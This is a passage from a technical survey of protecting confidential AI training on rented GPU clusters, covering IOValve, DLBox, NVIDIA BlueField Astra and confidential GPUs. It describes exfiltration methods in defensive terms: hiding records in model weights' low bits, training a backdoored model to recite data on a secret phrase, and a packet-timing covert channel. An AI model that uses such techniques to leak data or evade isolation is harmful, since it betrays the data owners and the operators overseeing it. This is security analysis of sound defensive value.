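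By a rough calculation, the host's memory could not sustain full network speed. A server with eight H100s and a 400-gigabit link for each can send 400 gigabytes per second and receive another 400, since each link carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. Each byte has to be written to host memory and read back, so the memory must handle 1,600 gigabytes per second. Such a server typically has 16 memory channels of 38.4 gigabytes per second, or about 614 in total, though the processors' caches might absorb some of the traffic. The problem grows with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation, which provides 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU.

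The same difficulty applies to the DPU's memory. Both outgoing and incoming data have to enter and leave it, so a fully used 400-gigabit link would need 200 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 50 for the 100-gigabit link in the test. Lee and colleagues did not test whether BlueField-3 can sustain the higher rate.

The server would also need more than one DPU, because a single 400-gigabit card would give its eight GPUs only an eighth of their usual network capacity. The bank could replace every network card with an IOValve DPU, but it would then have to verify and manage eight DPUs per server, all of which would have to stay on schedule under load.

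One possible improvement is to let the DPU's DMA engine fetch data directly from GPU memory into DPU memory. The host's memory would then no longer limit the speed, and the NIC would still read only from DPU memory, which would preserve IOValve's separation. According to Wu and colleagues, BlueField cards can manage direct transfers that involve GPU memory. Adapting IOValve to do this would take engineering work, and the data would still have to pass through the DPU's memory.

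### From two servers to a thousand

IOValve sends to each partner server in turn, whether or not it has data for that partner. In the test each server had only one partner, so this added no overhead. The following figures are calculated from the prototype's settings, not measured. They assume a 100-gigabit link, 256-kibibyte messages and buffers with eight slots, and they ignore packet headers and the small reads that check each partner's buffer.

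| | 2 servers | 6 servers, all connected | 1,024 servers, all connected | 1,024 servers in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners per server | 1 | 5 | 1,023 | 2 |
| Capacity for each partner | 100 Gbit/s | 20 Gbit/s | 98 Mbit/s | 50 Gbit/s |
| Time between turns | 21 µs | 105 µs | 21 ms | 42 µs |
| Buffer memory on the DPU | 4 MiB | 20 MiB | 4 GiB | 8 MiB |

The setup in the third column is unworkable. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, each server sends close to 32 gigabytes of gradients per training step to the next server in the ring. This takes about 2.6 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but about 44 minutes at 98 megabits per second. During those 44 minutes, the DPU also sends dummy data to more than a thousand other servers.

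The remedy is to give each DPU only the partners the job needs. IOValve already requires the bank to name the partners before the job starts. In a ring, each server has two neighbours, and if NCCL sends half the data around the ring in each direction, the job can use the whole link. An observer would learn which servers exchange data, but that reveals nothing about the records as long as the bank chooses the pattern without input from the untrusted software.

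This works well only if the communication pattern is simple and known in advance. NCCL normally chooses its own routes, so the bank would have to make it follow the approved list. Large jobs often combine several ways of dividing a model, each with its own groups of servers. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, need exchanges among many servers, and the traffic depends on the data. IOValve would have to reserve capacity for every possible exchange and fill the unused part with dummy traffic.

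A fixed list also makes failures harder to handle. The DPUs accept no new partners until they reset, so replacing one broken server means resetting every DPU that communicates with it. In a cluster of a thousand servers, this would happen regularly.

Memory limits IOValve less than the table suggests. Four gibibytes is a quarter of the memory on the prototype's DPU, but IOValve does not need eight slots per buffer. Lee and colleagues varied the buffer size from 1 to 32 messages and found that throughput hardly changed, because the DPU waits for each real message to be acknowledged before it sends the next. With one slot each, the buffers for 1,023 partners would take about half a gibibyte.

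The speed of the regularizing hardware may not be the main obstacle either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for checking what data centres compute, states that engineers have built and tested devices that even out packet timing at more than 100 gigabits per second. It also estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving a language model sends only about 40 gigabytes per second outside the cluster, less than one 400-gigabit link between two training servers can carry. A guard around the whole cluster would have far less traffic to handle than a guard on each server. But the bank cannot rely on a cluster-wide guard, because it distrusts the cloud provider's switches inside the cluster and needs to protect traffic before it reaches them.

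More than a year after the IOValve paper, there appears to be no published test of the design on a larger cluster. Al Sadi and colleagues cite IOValve in November 2026 as one of several systems that reduce leakage from sandboxes, but MICA takes a different approach and does not extend it. For a job like the bank's, with six servers and a regular communication pattern, IOValve looks practical if the bank accepts a slower network. Scaling it to a thousand modern GPU servers remains a design problem.

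### Leaking the data through the finished model

Even a perfect IOValve has to let the trained model out. The malicious library helps produce that model, so it can hide the bank's records in the weights.

*DLBOX* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2025) studies this problem. In its main example, a hospital lets a start-up train a model on its medical images. The start-up writes the training code and receives the finished model, but should not get the images. Data owners often make such developers work in an air-gapped environment and check that only the model leaves. IOValve gives the bank something similar in a rented data centre, with the same gap in the protection.

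The simplest attack is to write the data directly into the weights. The lowest-order bits of a model with 405 billion parameters can store about 50 gigabytes. Changing the lowest-order bit of a two-byte weight alters its value by less than 1%, so the model would probably still work well. An attacker can also use a codebook that assigns a bit of the model to each possible record, then set the bits for the records that were in the training data.

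Other attacks are harder to notice. The training code can add a term to its objective that pushes the weights to resemble the data while the model also learns its real task. It can release two versions of the model that differ only by one record's gradient, which may let an attacker reconstruct that record. It can also train on only one record, which makes that record easier to recover from the model.

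Hur and colleagues argue that no training method can rule out leakage entirely. A useful model has to depend on its training data, so someone who obtains enough information from such models can reconstruct some of the data. They don't prove this themselves but rely on earlier work on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much a result reveals about any one record. Their own system has a more modest goal, which is to allow only training that treats all records alike. It enforces three rules:

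- The training code must apply the same augmentation, such as random flipping of images, to every record.
- It must calculate the loss, the measure of the model's error, in the same way for every record and derive all gradients from these losses.
- It must update the model only by combining those gradients.

One part of DLBox isolates the developer's code from the training data in memory. Another tracks every calculation on the data and releases the model only if the training followed the rules. Both run in an AMD confidential virtual machine. In tests with image and language models, including BERT, T5 and GPT-2, DLBox blocked attacks that wrote data into the weights, made the model memorize records or isolated individual gradients. Training took 4% longer on average with DLBox.

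The bank could not simply add DLBox to IOValve. DLBox is designed to confine untrusted training code, but it relies on its own modified version of PyTorch to enforce the rules. Under IOValve's threat model, anything on the host may be malicious, including PyTorch. The DPU cannot do the checking because it receives only blocks of data bound for other servers, with no record of how the host calculated them. DLBox also shares processor hardware with the code it confines, and Lee and colleagues criticize such sandboxes because that sharing creates covert channels.

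The risk depends on what the bank does with the model. If the weights stay on the bank's machines and only trusted employees use them, the attackers cannot read the hidden records. If the bank publishes the weights, anyone who knows the encoding can extract the records. A public chatbot carries some risk even if the weights stay private, because the library could have trained the model to recite records in response to a secret phrase. Rounding the weights on a clean machine before release would destroy data in the lowest bits but would not reliably remove what the model had memorized. If untrusted software trained a model on the bank's records, the bank should therefore treat the model as confidential, like the records.

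## BlueField Astra: the DPU controls the GPU network cards but does not carry their traffic

IOValve sends every message through the DPU, which slows the network. In NVIDIA's BlueField Astra (Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture), by contrast, the DPU controls what the GPUs' network cards may do, but the data goes straight through those cards. mashdigi mentioned Astra in its report on the launch of the BlueField-4 DPU. NVIDIA later presented the design at the CES trade show and then published an explanation on 7 January 2026.

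Astra is meant to close a security gap between a GPU cluster's two networks. *North-south* traffic runs between the cluster and the outside world, and includes users' requests, training data and finished models. *East-west* traffic runs among the GPU servers and is largely collective communication. According to NVIDIA, cloud providers already managed the north-south network from BlueField DPUs, while software on the host configured the east-west cards. A bare-metal tenant with root therefore could not change the north-south network's rules but might be able to change those on the east-west network, which is much faster and also connects to other customers' GPUs.

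### One DPU and eight network cards

NVIDIA built Astra for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs on removable trays. Each compute tray holds four GPUs, and each GPU connects to the east-west network at 1.6 terabits per second through ConnectX-9 SuperNICs. mashdigi lists the ConnectX-9 as an 800-gigabit card, so a tray needs eight of them. Each tray also has one BlueField-4, which handles the north-south traffic.

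A dedicated link connects the BlueField-4 to each ConnectX-9, so the DPU can program and monitor the cards without going through the host's processor. NVIDIA's January post does not name the type of link. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's talk at a chip-design conference, suggests that it is PCIe.

The cloud operator enters its policies through the DPU's out-of-band port, a separate port for management traffic. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 datasheet lists this port at 1 gigabit per second, which is enough for sending rules. Software on the DPU's Arm cores then turns the policies into settings for each ConnectX-9 network card. This software includes Open vSwitch, a widely used virtual switch, and other parts of DOCA, which NVIDIA moved from the host to the DPU for this purpose. The card stores the resulting rules and applies them to packets in hardware.

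The DPU also sets up the network and storage, starts the host and loads its operating system over the network, according to NVIDIA's August 2026 post on BlueField-4. The rules are therefore in place before any of the tenant's software runs, much as Amazon's Nitro Controller checks a server before letting its processors start.

Astra does not cover every connection that leaves the tray, because the compute node's GPUs also communicate through NVLink, a separate and faster set of links within the rack. NVIDIA writes that the DPU now controls "all network I/O" of the node, but in its posts it applies Astra's policies only to the north-south and east-west networks. An operator who divided one rack between two customers would need another way to separate them on NVLink.

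### A root user tries to move the tenant boundary

Suppose a cloud operator rents some trays to the bank and others to a stranger. The operator gives each customer a virtual network, and rules in the ConnectX-9 cards drop any packet that would cross between the two. The stranger has root and wants to join the bank's network.

On a server without Astra, the stranger could use the card's administration tools on the host to rewrite the rules or change the virtual network's number. This would probably succeed if the operator's only protection were host software, because root can change or remove that software.

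Under Astra, the same attempt should fail at the first step. According to NVIDIA, tenants can use the card to move data but cannot access its management functions. The January post does not explain whether the card hides those functions from the host or rejects the host's commands. Either way, wiping the server and installing another operating system would not help the stranger, because the policy is on the DPU and the rules are in the card.

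To change the policy at its source, the stranger would have to reach the operator's management network or take over the BlueField-4. The DPU is the more exposed of the two because it plugs into the host. If BlueField-4 trusts its host by default, as BlueField-3 does, an operator would need to restrict the host before relying on Astra. A takeover of this DPU would also be more serious than before, because the intruder would control the rules for every network card in the tray.

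### The same user sends ordinary RDMA traffic

When the stranger's training program sends gradients to another of the stranger's own trays, the DPU has almost nothing to do:

1. The program queues the message and the ConnectX-9 fetches it, as any RNIC would.
2. The card compares the packets with the rules that the DPU has installed. The destination is one of the stranger's own trays, so it sends them.
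3. The DPU collects the card's traffic statistics, but the message never enters the DPU's memory.

If the stranger addressed the same message to one of the bank's trays, the card would drop it at the second step, even if it were a valid RDMA request from a queue the stranger controls.

NVIDIA does not describe what happens to a packet that matches no rule. On BlueField-3, it would normally take the slow path through the Arm cores. An operator could avoid this by installing all the rules in advance, which is practical if a tenant's trays don't change during a job.

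Astra uses the direct wiring described earlier, but puts the network cards' controls on the DPU. Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter is similar, except that a Nitro card both runs the operator's control software and carries the traffic, while Astra lets one DPU control eight other cards.

According to NVIDIA's August post, the ConnectX-9 cards carry the tenant's traffic and enforce the policies, while the BlueField-4 installs the policies and monitors the results. The performance chart in NVIDIA's Hot Chips talk supports this description because it shows total bandwidth rising in proportion to the number of cards, which could not happen if all the data had to pass through one DPU. ServeTheHome reports that NVIDIA described the DPU in the same talk as owning the data path, which suggests a larger role, but the August post is more precise.

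### Why the DPU cannot carry the traffic

The four east-west paths provide 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 terabits per second, and the path through the DPU provides 0.8. NVIDIA adds the two to get 7.2 terabits per second per tray. If all GPU traffic passed through the DPU, the GPUs would have an eighth of their normal network bandwidth, and less whenever the tray was also loading training data.

In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, each GPU sends close to 32 gigabytes of gradients per training step. Sending them over the GPU's own 200-gigabyte-per-second path takes 0.16 seconds. If the traffic went through the DPU, the tray's four GPUs would share 100 gigabytes per second and need 1.28 seconds. If each step also includes one second of computation that doesn't overlap with the transfer, the step would take 2.28 seconds instead of 1.16, almost twice as long.

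Adding network ports to the DPU would not solve the problem, because BlueField-4 connects to the host through 16 lanes of sixth-generation PCIe, which carry only roughly 1 terabit per second in each direction. A design like IOValve would also run out of memory bandwidth. At 6.4 terabits per second in both directions, it would need 3,200 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, while ServeTheHome lists BlueField-4 at 275 gigabytes per second.

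By the same calculation, BlueField-4 would need 400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth to run IOValve at the full speed of its own 800-gigabit port. It has slightly less than that, so it couldn't reach even that speed unless its caches absorbed some of the traffic. BlueField-4 has four times the memory bandwidth of BlueField-3 but also twice the network speed, so copying every message through the DPU remains difficult on the newest hardware.

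The operator could instead put a DPU on every path. At Hot Chips, NVIDIA argued that giving each network card its own processor, memory and management connection would take four times as much power as Astra. NVIDIA was comparing its own product with an alternative, and ServeTheHome reports no calculation behind the figure. It is plausible that Astra uses less power, since eight DPUs need eight sets of processors and memory and Astra needs one.

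| Arrangement | East-west capacity per tray | Could the DPU reshape each message? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPU carries all the traffic | At most 0.8 Tbit/s | Yes | GPUs wait up to eight times as long for the network |
| One DPU on each of the eight card paths | Up to 6.4 Tbit/s | Yes, if its memory can keep up | Four times the power, by NVIDIA's estimate |
| Astra | 6.4 Tbit/s | No | The tenant controls what leaves and when |

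Astra should therefore slow a training job very little, because the data takes the same route as before, GPUDirect RDMA can still work, and the card checks the rules in hardware. But the chart from Hot Chips measures bandwidth and does not compare the same training job with and without Astra. That comparison would also show whether the rule checks add delay.

### What the tenant still controls

Astra's rules can restrict where the bank's servers send data, but not what they send to a permitted destination. As on a Nitro server, the malicious library could pass customer records among the bank's trays and then send them out through any permitted north-south connection.

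The library also controls when messages leave and how long they are. A 1.6-terabit-per-second path can carry one megabyte in 5 microseconds. The library could divide time into 5-microsecond slots and send a one-megabyte message for each 1 and nothing for each 0. In theory this would signal 200,000 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in 1.3 milliseconds. Other traffic and varying delays would make a real channel much slower, but even a small fraction of that rate would be enough to leak a key.

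NVIDIA's August post says Astra coordinates encryption and keys across the server's networks, but encryption would not hide this signal. Anyone who controlled the operator's DPU might also control the keys.

The DPU's monitoring could even make the signals easier to read. In a demonstration at Hot Chips, a BlueField-4 displayed the traffic on all the ConnectX-9 cards in its tray. Operators can use such data to find faults and attacks, but a rogue employee with access to it could also watch for the library's pattern of busy and idle periods without tapping a switch. The channel's maximum speed depends on how often the DPU reads the counters, which NVIDIA's posts do not specify.

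None of Astra's published features regularizes traffic, as IOValve does, to close the timing channel. Limiting each tenant's sending rate would not close it, because the library could still send less than the limit and use the pauses as a signal.

Astra is meant to stop a hostile tenant from reconfiguring the network or reaching another tenant, so these are not failures for a cloud operator. The bank would still need a guard that handles the messages themselves.

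### Scale-In

In August 2026 NVIDIA introduced Scale-In, its name for a north-south network that connects the GPU servers to users, storage and other services. The network is built from BlueField-4, DOCA and NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet switches. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Gilad Shainer, who leads NVIDIA's networking business, on the reason for it. He says a cluster running many AI agents has to keep them "contained in their sandbox", and that this requires security in memory and storage as well as on the network.

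Astra extends Scale-In's policies to the east-west network, but Scale-In does not change the route of the GPU traffic. When an operator creates a private network for the bank, DOCA's routing software applies the policy to north-south traffic on the BlueField-4, and Open vSwitch sets the corresponding rules for the east-west cards. Without Astra, an operator who moved a tray from the bank to another customer would have to update two systems, and updating only one could leave the tray on the bank's GPU network.

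The same DPU can also run programs that manage storage and other equipment, as well as DOCA Argus, which looks for intruders in the host's memory. This saves hardware and lets the operator manage the tray from one place. But it also puts more software on the DPU that controls all the network cards, so a serious flaw in one of these services might expose the rest. BlueField-4's datasheet lists "isolated trust domains" among its security features. These might limit such damage, but the datasheet does not explain how they separate the services.

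Scale-In's published performance figures measure storage access. In NVIDIA's tests, Spectrum-X gave 1.5 times faster access to 5-gigabyte files than ordinary Ethernet equipment, and 1.3 times faster access to 50-gigabyte files. These figures are not evidence that isolation holds against a hostile tenant.

### What has shipped, and on which networks

*Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reported in July that a Vera Rubin NVL72 was running OpenAI workloads at an NVIDIA laboratory, and AWS now rents out Vera Rubin servers. This shows that the hardware exists, but not that any operator is using Astra. AWS has its own Nitro cards for the same purpose.

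NVIDIA's software documents leave Astra's status unclear. The BlueField-4 datasheet, dated June 2026, lists Astra for "select NVIDIA Rubin platforms" with ConnectX-9 cards. According to a footnote, the list describes what the hardware can do, and the DOCA release notes show which features are available.

NVIDIA's DOCA release notes show support arriving in stages. The *DOCA Release Notes* for version 3.4.0, from April 2026, did not list the ConnectX-9, and version 3.5.0, from July, added it. But *Supported Platforms and NIC Firmware Versions* for 3.5.0 lists firmware for the ConnectX-9, BlueField-2 and BlueField-3, and none for BlueField-4. *Changes and New Features* for the same release does not mention Astra.

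For the October release, 3.6.0, NVIDIA's *Customer Affecting Changes* page mentions BlueField-4 only in a warning that it does not support a discontinued programming language. The page covers compatibility rather than new features, so it doesn't rule out Astra support. NVIDIA may also supply early versions to large cloud companies privately. An operator planning to depend on Astra should ask NVIDIA to state in writing which software release supports it on the exact server model.

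Ethernet is the only east-west network that NVIDIA clearly says Astra covers. The January post refers to Ethernet SuperNICs, and Open vSwitch, the program that sets the east-west rules, works with Ethernet traffic. The BlueField-4 datasheet lists both Ethernet and InfiniBand, and NVIDIA's *DOCA Release Notes* for version 3.5.0 list both for the ConnectX-9. But a card that supports InfiniBand does not necessarily support Astra on it. Until NVIDIA explains how the DPU's policies work with InfiniBand's subnet manager, a customer with an InfiniBand cluster should not assume that Astra protects it.

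At Hot Chips, ServeTheHome saw NVIDIA demonstrate that a DPU could monitor all the cards in a working Vera Rubin system, but NVIDIA was not trying to break the boundary. A useful independent test would give the testers root on one tray and have them try to change the cards' rules and firmware, take over the DPU, and reach a second tenant's tray. They should repeat the attempts while the server restarts and while the operator moves a tray from one customer to another. In both cases the DPU must replace rules on several cards, and a card that briefly kept its old rules could let traffic through.

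## Confidential GPUs: encryption around the processor and GPU instead of a guard at the network card

A confidential GPU protects a training job from the network card instead of putting a guard on the card. The bank would run its job in a confidential virtual machine and attach GPUs whose memory only that virtual machine can access. The hypervisor, the cloud operator's administrators, the network card and any DPU should then have access only to encrypted data.

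NVIDIA introduced this feature with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but has published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by recording the traffic between an H100 and its drivers.

The attacker in NVIDIA's threat model can control the hypervisor, tap the PCIe bus and try to replace the GPU's firmware. The model covers some physical attacks that IOValve leaves out, but not opening the chip's package to probe the GPU's memory. The bank has to trust the processor, the GPU and all the software inside the virtual machine.

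### How the GPU closes itself to the rest of the server

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory through windows on the PCIe bus. In confidential mode, the GPU filters access to both.

Gu and colleagues tested the register filter by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time. Of the roughly 4.2 million addresses, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error without confidential mode, and only 1,042 did with it, about 320 times fewer. In slides for the same work, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) say that the filter "hides 99.78% control registers". That figure overstates how much there was to hide, because it is the share of addresses that returned zero, and most addresses had returned errors even without the filter. NVIDIA has not documented what the remaining 1,042 addresses do.

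The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and rejects PCIe requests for it. Data in the region is in plaintext because the GPU has to compute with it. Once a program on the GPU has used protected memory, the GPU stops that program from accessing any memory outside the region. Only the GPU's copy engines, which move data in bulk, can take data out, and they encrypt it first.

The GPU and the virtual machine establish trust when they start up:

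1. A security processor inside the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret through SPDM, the protocol that BlueField also uses for attestation. They derive 44 keys from it, 32 of them for the copy engines.
3. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings with a key that depends on a secret fixed in the chip during manufacture.
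4. Software in the virtual machine compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. If they match, the bank can set the GPU to ready and send it work.

### Crossing PCIe through a staging buffer

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the virtual machine cannot directly read the GPU's protected region. They exchange data through a *staging buffer*, an area of the server's memory that the GPU, the virtual machine and the hypervisor can all access.

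To send training data to the GPU, the driver encrypts it with one of the shared keys and puts the ciphertext in the buffer. A copy engine fetches it by DMA, decrypts it, checks that nobody has altered it and writes the data to the protected region. Results take the same route in reverse. Both sides count the messages, so an attacker cannot replay an old one.

Gu and colleagues could not trace the bulk data the whole way, because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, handles it in closed code. They saw CUDA collect the right keys and inferred the rest. Asad and Grunseid (2026) give more direct evidence from the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. When they copied 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the virtual machine, 8.44 gibibytes passed through the processor's decryption library.

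This route is slow because only about one processor core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for large transfers. Adding threads didn't help, and with 16 threads the speed towards the GPU fell to 5.4 gigabytes per second. In another test, they measured 3.5 gigabytes per second with confidential mode and 51.6 without it, compared with the 50 gigabytes per second that a 400-gigabit network link carries.

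The hypervisor can also see when commands pass through the staging buffer, because the driver and the GPU encrypt the contents of their control messages but not the queue positions and sequence numbers. Gu and colleagues found that the hypervisor could also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. Large control transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so the timing could reveal a transfer's size. Gu and colleagues do not report recovering any of the job's data this way.

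### From one server's GPU to another's

Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. This is necessary because the protected region holds the bank's data in plaintext, and an untrusted network card that could read the region could copy the data. The card's encryption hardware would not help, because the card would receive the plaintext before encrypting it.

The gradients therefore have to go through the processors at both ends. Suppose a GPU on server A has gradients for a GPU on server B:

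| Step | Where the data goes | Encryption work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From A's GPU to a staging buffer in A's memory | The GPU encrypts |
| 2 | Into the virtual machine's private memory on A | The processor decrypts |
| 3 | Into a buffer that A's network card can read | The processor encrypts for B |
| 4 | Over the network into a shared buffer on B | None |
| 5 | Into the virtual machine's private memory on B | The processor decrypts |
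| 6 | Into a staging buffer for B's GPU | The processor encrypts |
| 7 | Into the protected memory of B's GPU | The GPU decrypts |

In total, this takes seven copies, three encryptions and three decryptions, whereas GPUDirect RDMA needs a single transfer. The processors do four of the six cryptographic operations. Careful programming could merge steps 2 and 3, and steps 5 and 6, which would save two copies but no encryption. These counts exclude the encryption of the virtual machine's private memory, which the processor's hardware does automatically.

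The sequence repeats each time gradients pass from one server to the next, because each GPU has to decrypt what it receives before adding its own numbers. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, a 400-gigabit link carries each GPU's 32 gigabytes of gradients in 0.64 seconds, but the staging buffer, at 10 gigabytes per second, takes at least 3.2 seconds. Each GPU also receives as much as it sends, so if both directions share one core, the time doubles to 6.4 seconds.

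More cores would help only up to a point. A server with eight such links can send 400 gigabytes per second and receive another 400. Asad and Grunseid found that one core can encrypt at most about 13.9 gigabytes per second, so the network encryption alone would occupy about 58 cores. The staging buffers would need about 58 more.

The GPUs could avoid this detour without trusting the network card if they encrypted the gradients for each other. Gu and colleagues describe such a scheme for GPUs in the same server. The sending GPU puts encrypted data in the small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU fetches it from there. A network card could in principle carry the encrypted data to another server, but confidential mode currently doesn't let the card access GPU memory directly.

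### Admitting the network card to the trusted computing base

The industry plans to solve this by letting the virtual machine verify a device and then trust it. The plan combines SPDM with two other standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic on the PCIe link in hardware, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential virtual machine. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for hardware-protected areas such as confidential virtual machines.

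When an operator assigns a network card to the bank's virtual machine, trusted firmware on the server retrieves the card's identity and measurements. The virtual machine checks them and accepts or rejects the card. The card and the processor encrypt their link, and the IOMMU then lets the card read and write the virtual machine's private memory.

If the virtual machine accepts both the GPU and the network card, one RDMA transfer can replace the seven steps. Server A's network card would read the gradients from GPU memory over an encrypted PCIe link and encrypt them for the network. Server B's card would decrypt them and write them to that server's GPU over another encrypted link. The data would still be encrypted three times, but the devices' hardware would do all of the encryption.

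In return, the bank has to trust the card, which now handles plaintext. A flaw in the card's firmware could expose the gradients. If the card is a DPU that runs the operator's software, the bank also has to know what that software does, but a signed measurement only identifies which version is running.

Li, Srivastava and Yan (2024), in *Bridge the Future*, argue against encrypting network traffic on the PCIe link. A confidential virtual machine already has to encrypt its packets before they leave the server, so encrypting them again on the link adds work but no security. Their alternative, FOLIO, keeps the network card outside the trust boundary and speeds up the software that copies packets to it. They estimate that FOLIO comes within 6% of the best performance a trusted card could give.

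That estimate compares FOLIO with a projection for a trusted card, because none was available to test. The experiments also used a 10-gigabit card and data that started in the processor's memory. Gradients start in GPU memory, so FOLIO would speed up the middle of the transfer but leave the slow staging buffers at both ends.

### What supports trusted devices in 2026

NVIDIA's GPUs do not yet appear to work this way in practice:

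| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 | Staging buffers only, according to the notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590 |
| Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 | Planned, but staging buffers only with driver 590 and still in Asad and Grunseid's June 2026 tests with driver 595 |
| Server processors | Intel and AMD have published designs, TDX Connect and SEV-TIO |
| Linux | First support for link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, February 2026, with more planned |
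| NICs and DPUs | Neither Gu and colleagues nor Asad and Grunseid name one that a virtual machine can admit together with an NVIDIA GPU |

The processor, its firmware, the hypervisor, Linux, the GPU and the network card all have to support the same arrangement. A bank that needs direct transfers between confidential GPUs on different servers should ask the cloud operator to demonstrate one, because a data sheet that lists TDISP for a single device doesn't show that all the parts work together.

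### Overheads within one server

Traffic between GPUs in the same server normally uses NVLink rather than the network card. On H100 servers, NVIDIA's "Protected PCIe" mode lets one virtual machine use several confidential GPUs, but it leaves the traffic between them unencrypted to save time, so someone who tapped those links could read gradients. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware.

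Lee, Wang and colleagues, a different group from IOValve's, studied how much this encryption might slow training in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary drivers, so they wrote their own encryption programs for the GPUs and added them to ordinary training. On a single GPU, where they could compare this emulation with a real confidential H100, the running times for language models differed by only 1.3% on average.

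The encryption overhead grows with the number of messages. In a ring of *n* GPUs, an AllReduce has 2(*n* − 1) steps. Every GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another in each step, so it performs 4(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations per AllReduce. PyTorch splits the gradients into many AllReduces so that it can start sending before the computation ends. For GPT-2 XL, an older language model, it ran 142 of them per training step. With four GPUs, each GPU therefore performs 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 cryptographic operations per training step.

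A training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average across six models. For GPT-2 XL, it took 41.6 times as long on four GPUs and 81.8 times as long on eight. Lee, Wang and colleagues reduced the four-GPU figure for GPT-2 XL to 3.03 by making PyTorch combine its gradients into fewer, larger messages.

Blackwell's encryption hardware does far better. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, trained models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with and without confidential mode. The two studies and two others of text generation give very different figures:

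| Study and hardware | Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Wang and colleagues, four GPUs, emulated encryption | Training six models | 8.68 times as long on average |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 13% longer |
| The same | Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 24% longer |
| The same | Training a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters | 11% longer |
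| EnclaveX, one H200 | Generating text with Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% to 62.8% lower throughput |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, one H100 | Generating text while swapping models | Throughput 45% to 70% higher without it |

The emulation probably exaggerates the overhead on current hardware. General-purpose GPU programs do this encryption slowly, and GPT-2 XL ran with one example at a time, so there was little computation relative to the messages. The Blackwell results are a better guide for a single server, but their headline range of 10 to 13% for training leaves out the 8-bit result. Asad and Grunseid also report a 10% loss of AllReduce bandwidth on NVLink, but their figures show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is 16%.

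In *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), the loss was largest for single requests and smallest for batches of 64. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that much of this loss may come from software. They saw losses of 34% to 39% on a single B200 when confidential mode forced the program to wait for each copy from the GPU. After they moved the copying to a separate thread and grouped the GPU's commands, the loss fell below 1% for most workloads. *EnclaveX* used a different GPU and software, so the same changes might not help it as much.

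Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) attribute their result in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* mainly to loading models through the encrypted route. A training job loads its model much less often, but it would incur similar overhead whenever it saved or restored a copy of the model.

### Overheads across several servers

None of these studies measured training across several servers. Lee, Wang and colleagues explain that beyond eight GPUs, the gradients usually have to pass through the processors, and the processors' encryption becomes the main bottleneck. Asad and Grunseid say they did not test transfers between servers.

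The bank's job spans six servers, so the 11% to 13% figures cover only the part of its communication that stays inside each server. The calculation above suggests that the rest could be several times slower than over an ordinary network. The slowdown of the whole job depends on how much of the communication time the GPUs can spend computing. IOValve's small overheads were measured on two servers, but with much older GPUs, so they don't show which approach would be faster for the bank.

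### A security controller in front of the GPU

Confidential mode requires a recent GPU. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) protects older accelerators by placing a separate device between the accelerator and the rest of the server. Like a DPU guard, this device inspects traffic at a point that the server's software cannot bypass, but it sits on the path to the GPU rather than the path to the network.

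The device, a PCIe security controller, reads the header of every PCIe packet. It checks who sent the packet, what kind of request it is and which address it concerns. It then does one of four things:

- It blocks packets from unauthorized senders, such as a hypervisor trying to read GPU memory.
- It decrypts incoming data and encrypts outgoing data, and checks that nobody has altered either.
- It checks commands for tampering but leaves them unencrypted.
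- It passes harmless packets, such as interrupts, straight through.

A small program in the confidential virtual machine encrypts data for the controller, so the applications and the GPU's driver don't need changes. The data travels in plaintext between the controller and the GPU, so Wang and colleagues propose sealing both in a case with pressure and temperature sensors and including the sensors' status in the attestation report.

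Their prototype used an Intel Agilex 7 programmable chip and worked with three NVIDIA GPUs and accelerators from Tenstorrent and Enflame. With Llama 2 7B on an A100, it increased the total time to answer by 0.05% to 5.67%. Wang and colleagues say this range holds for all their measures, but the delay before the first word rose by up to 6.13%. To limit the slowdown, the prototype sends its control information in batches. Without that and other optimizations, answers took roughly ten times as long.

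All these tests generated text, and none trained a model across several GPUs. A training job would send gradients through the controller far more often. To reach another server, the gradients would still have to pass through the virtual machine and an untrusted network card.

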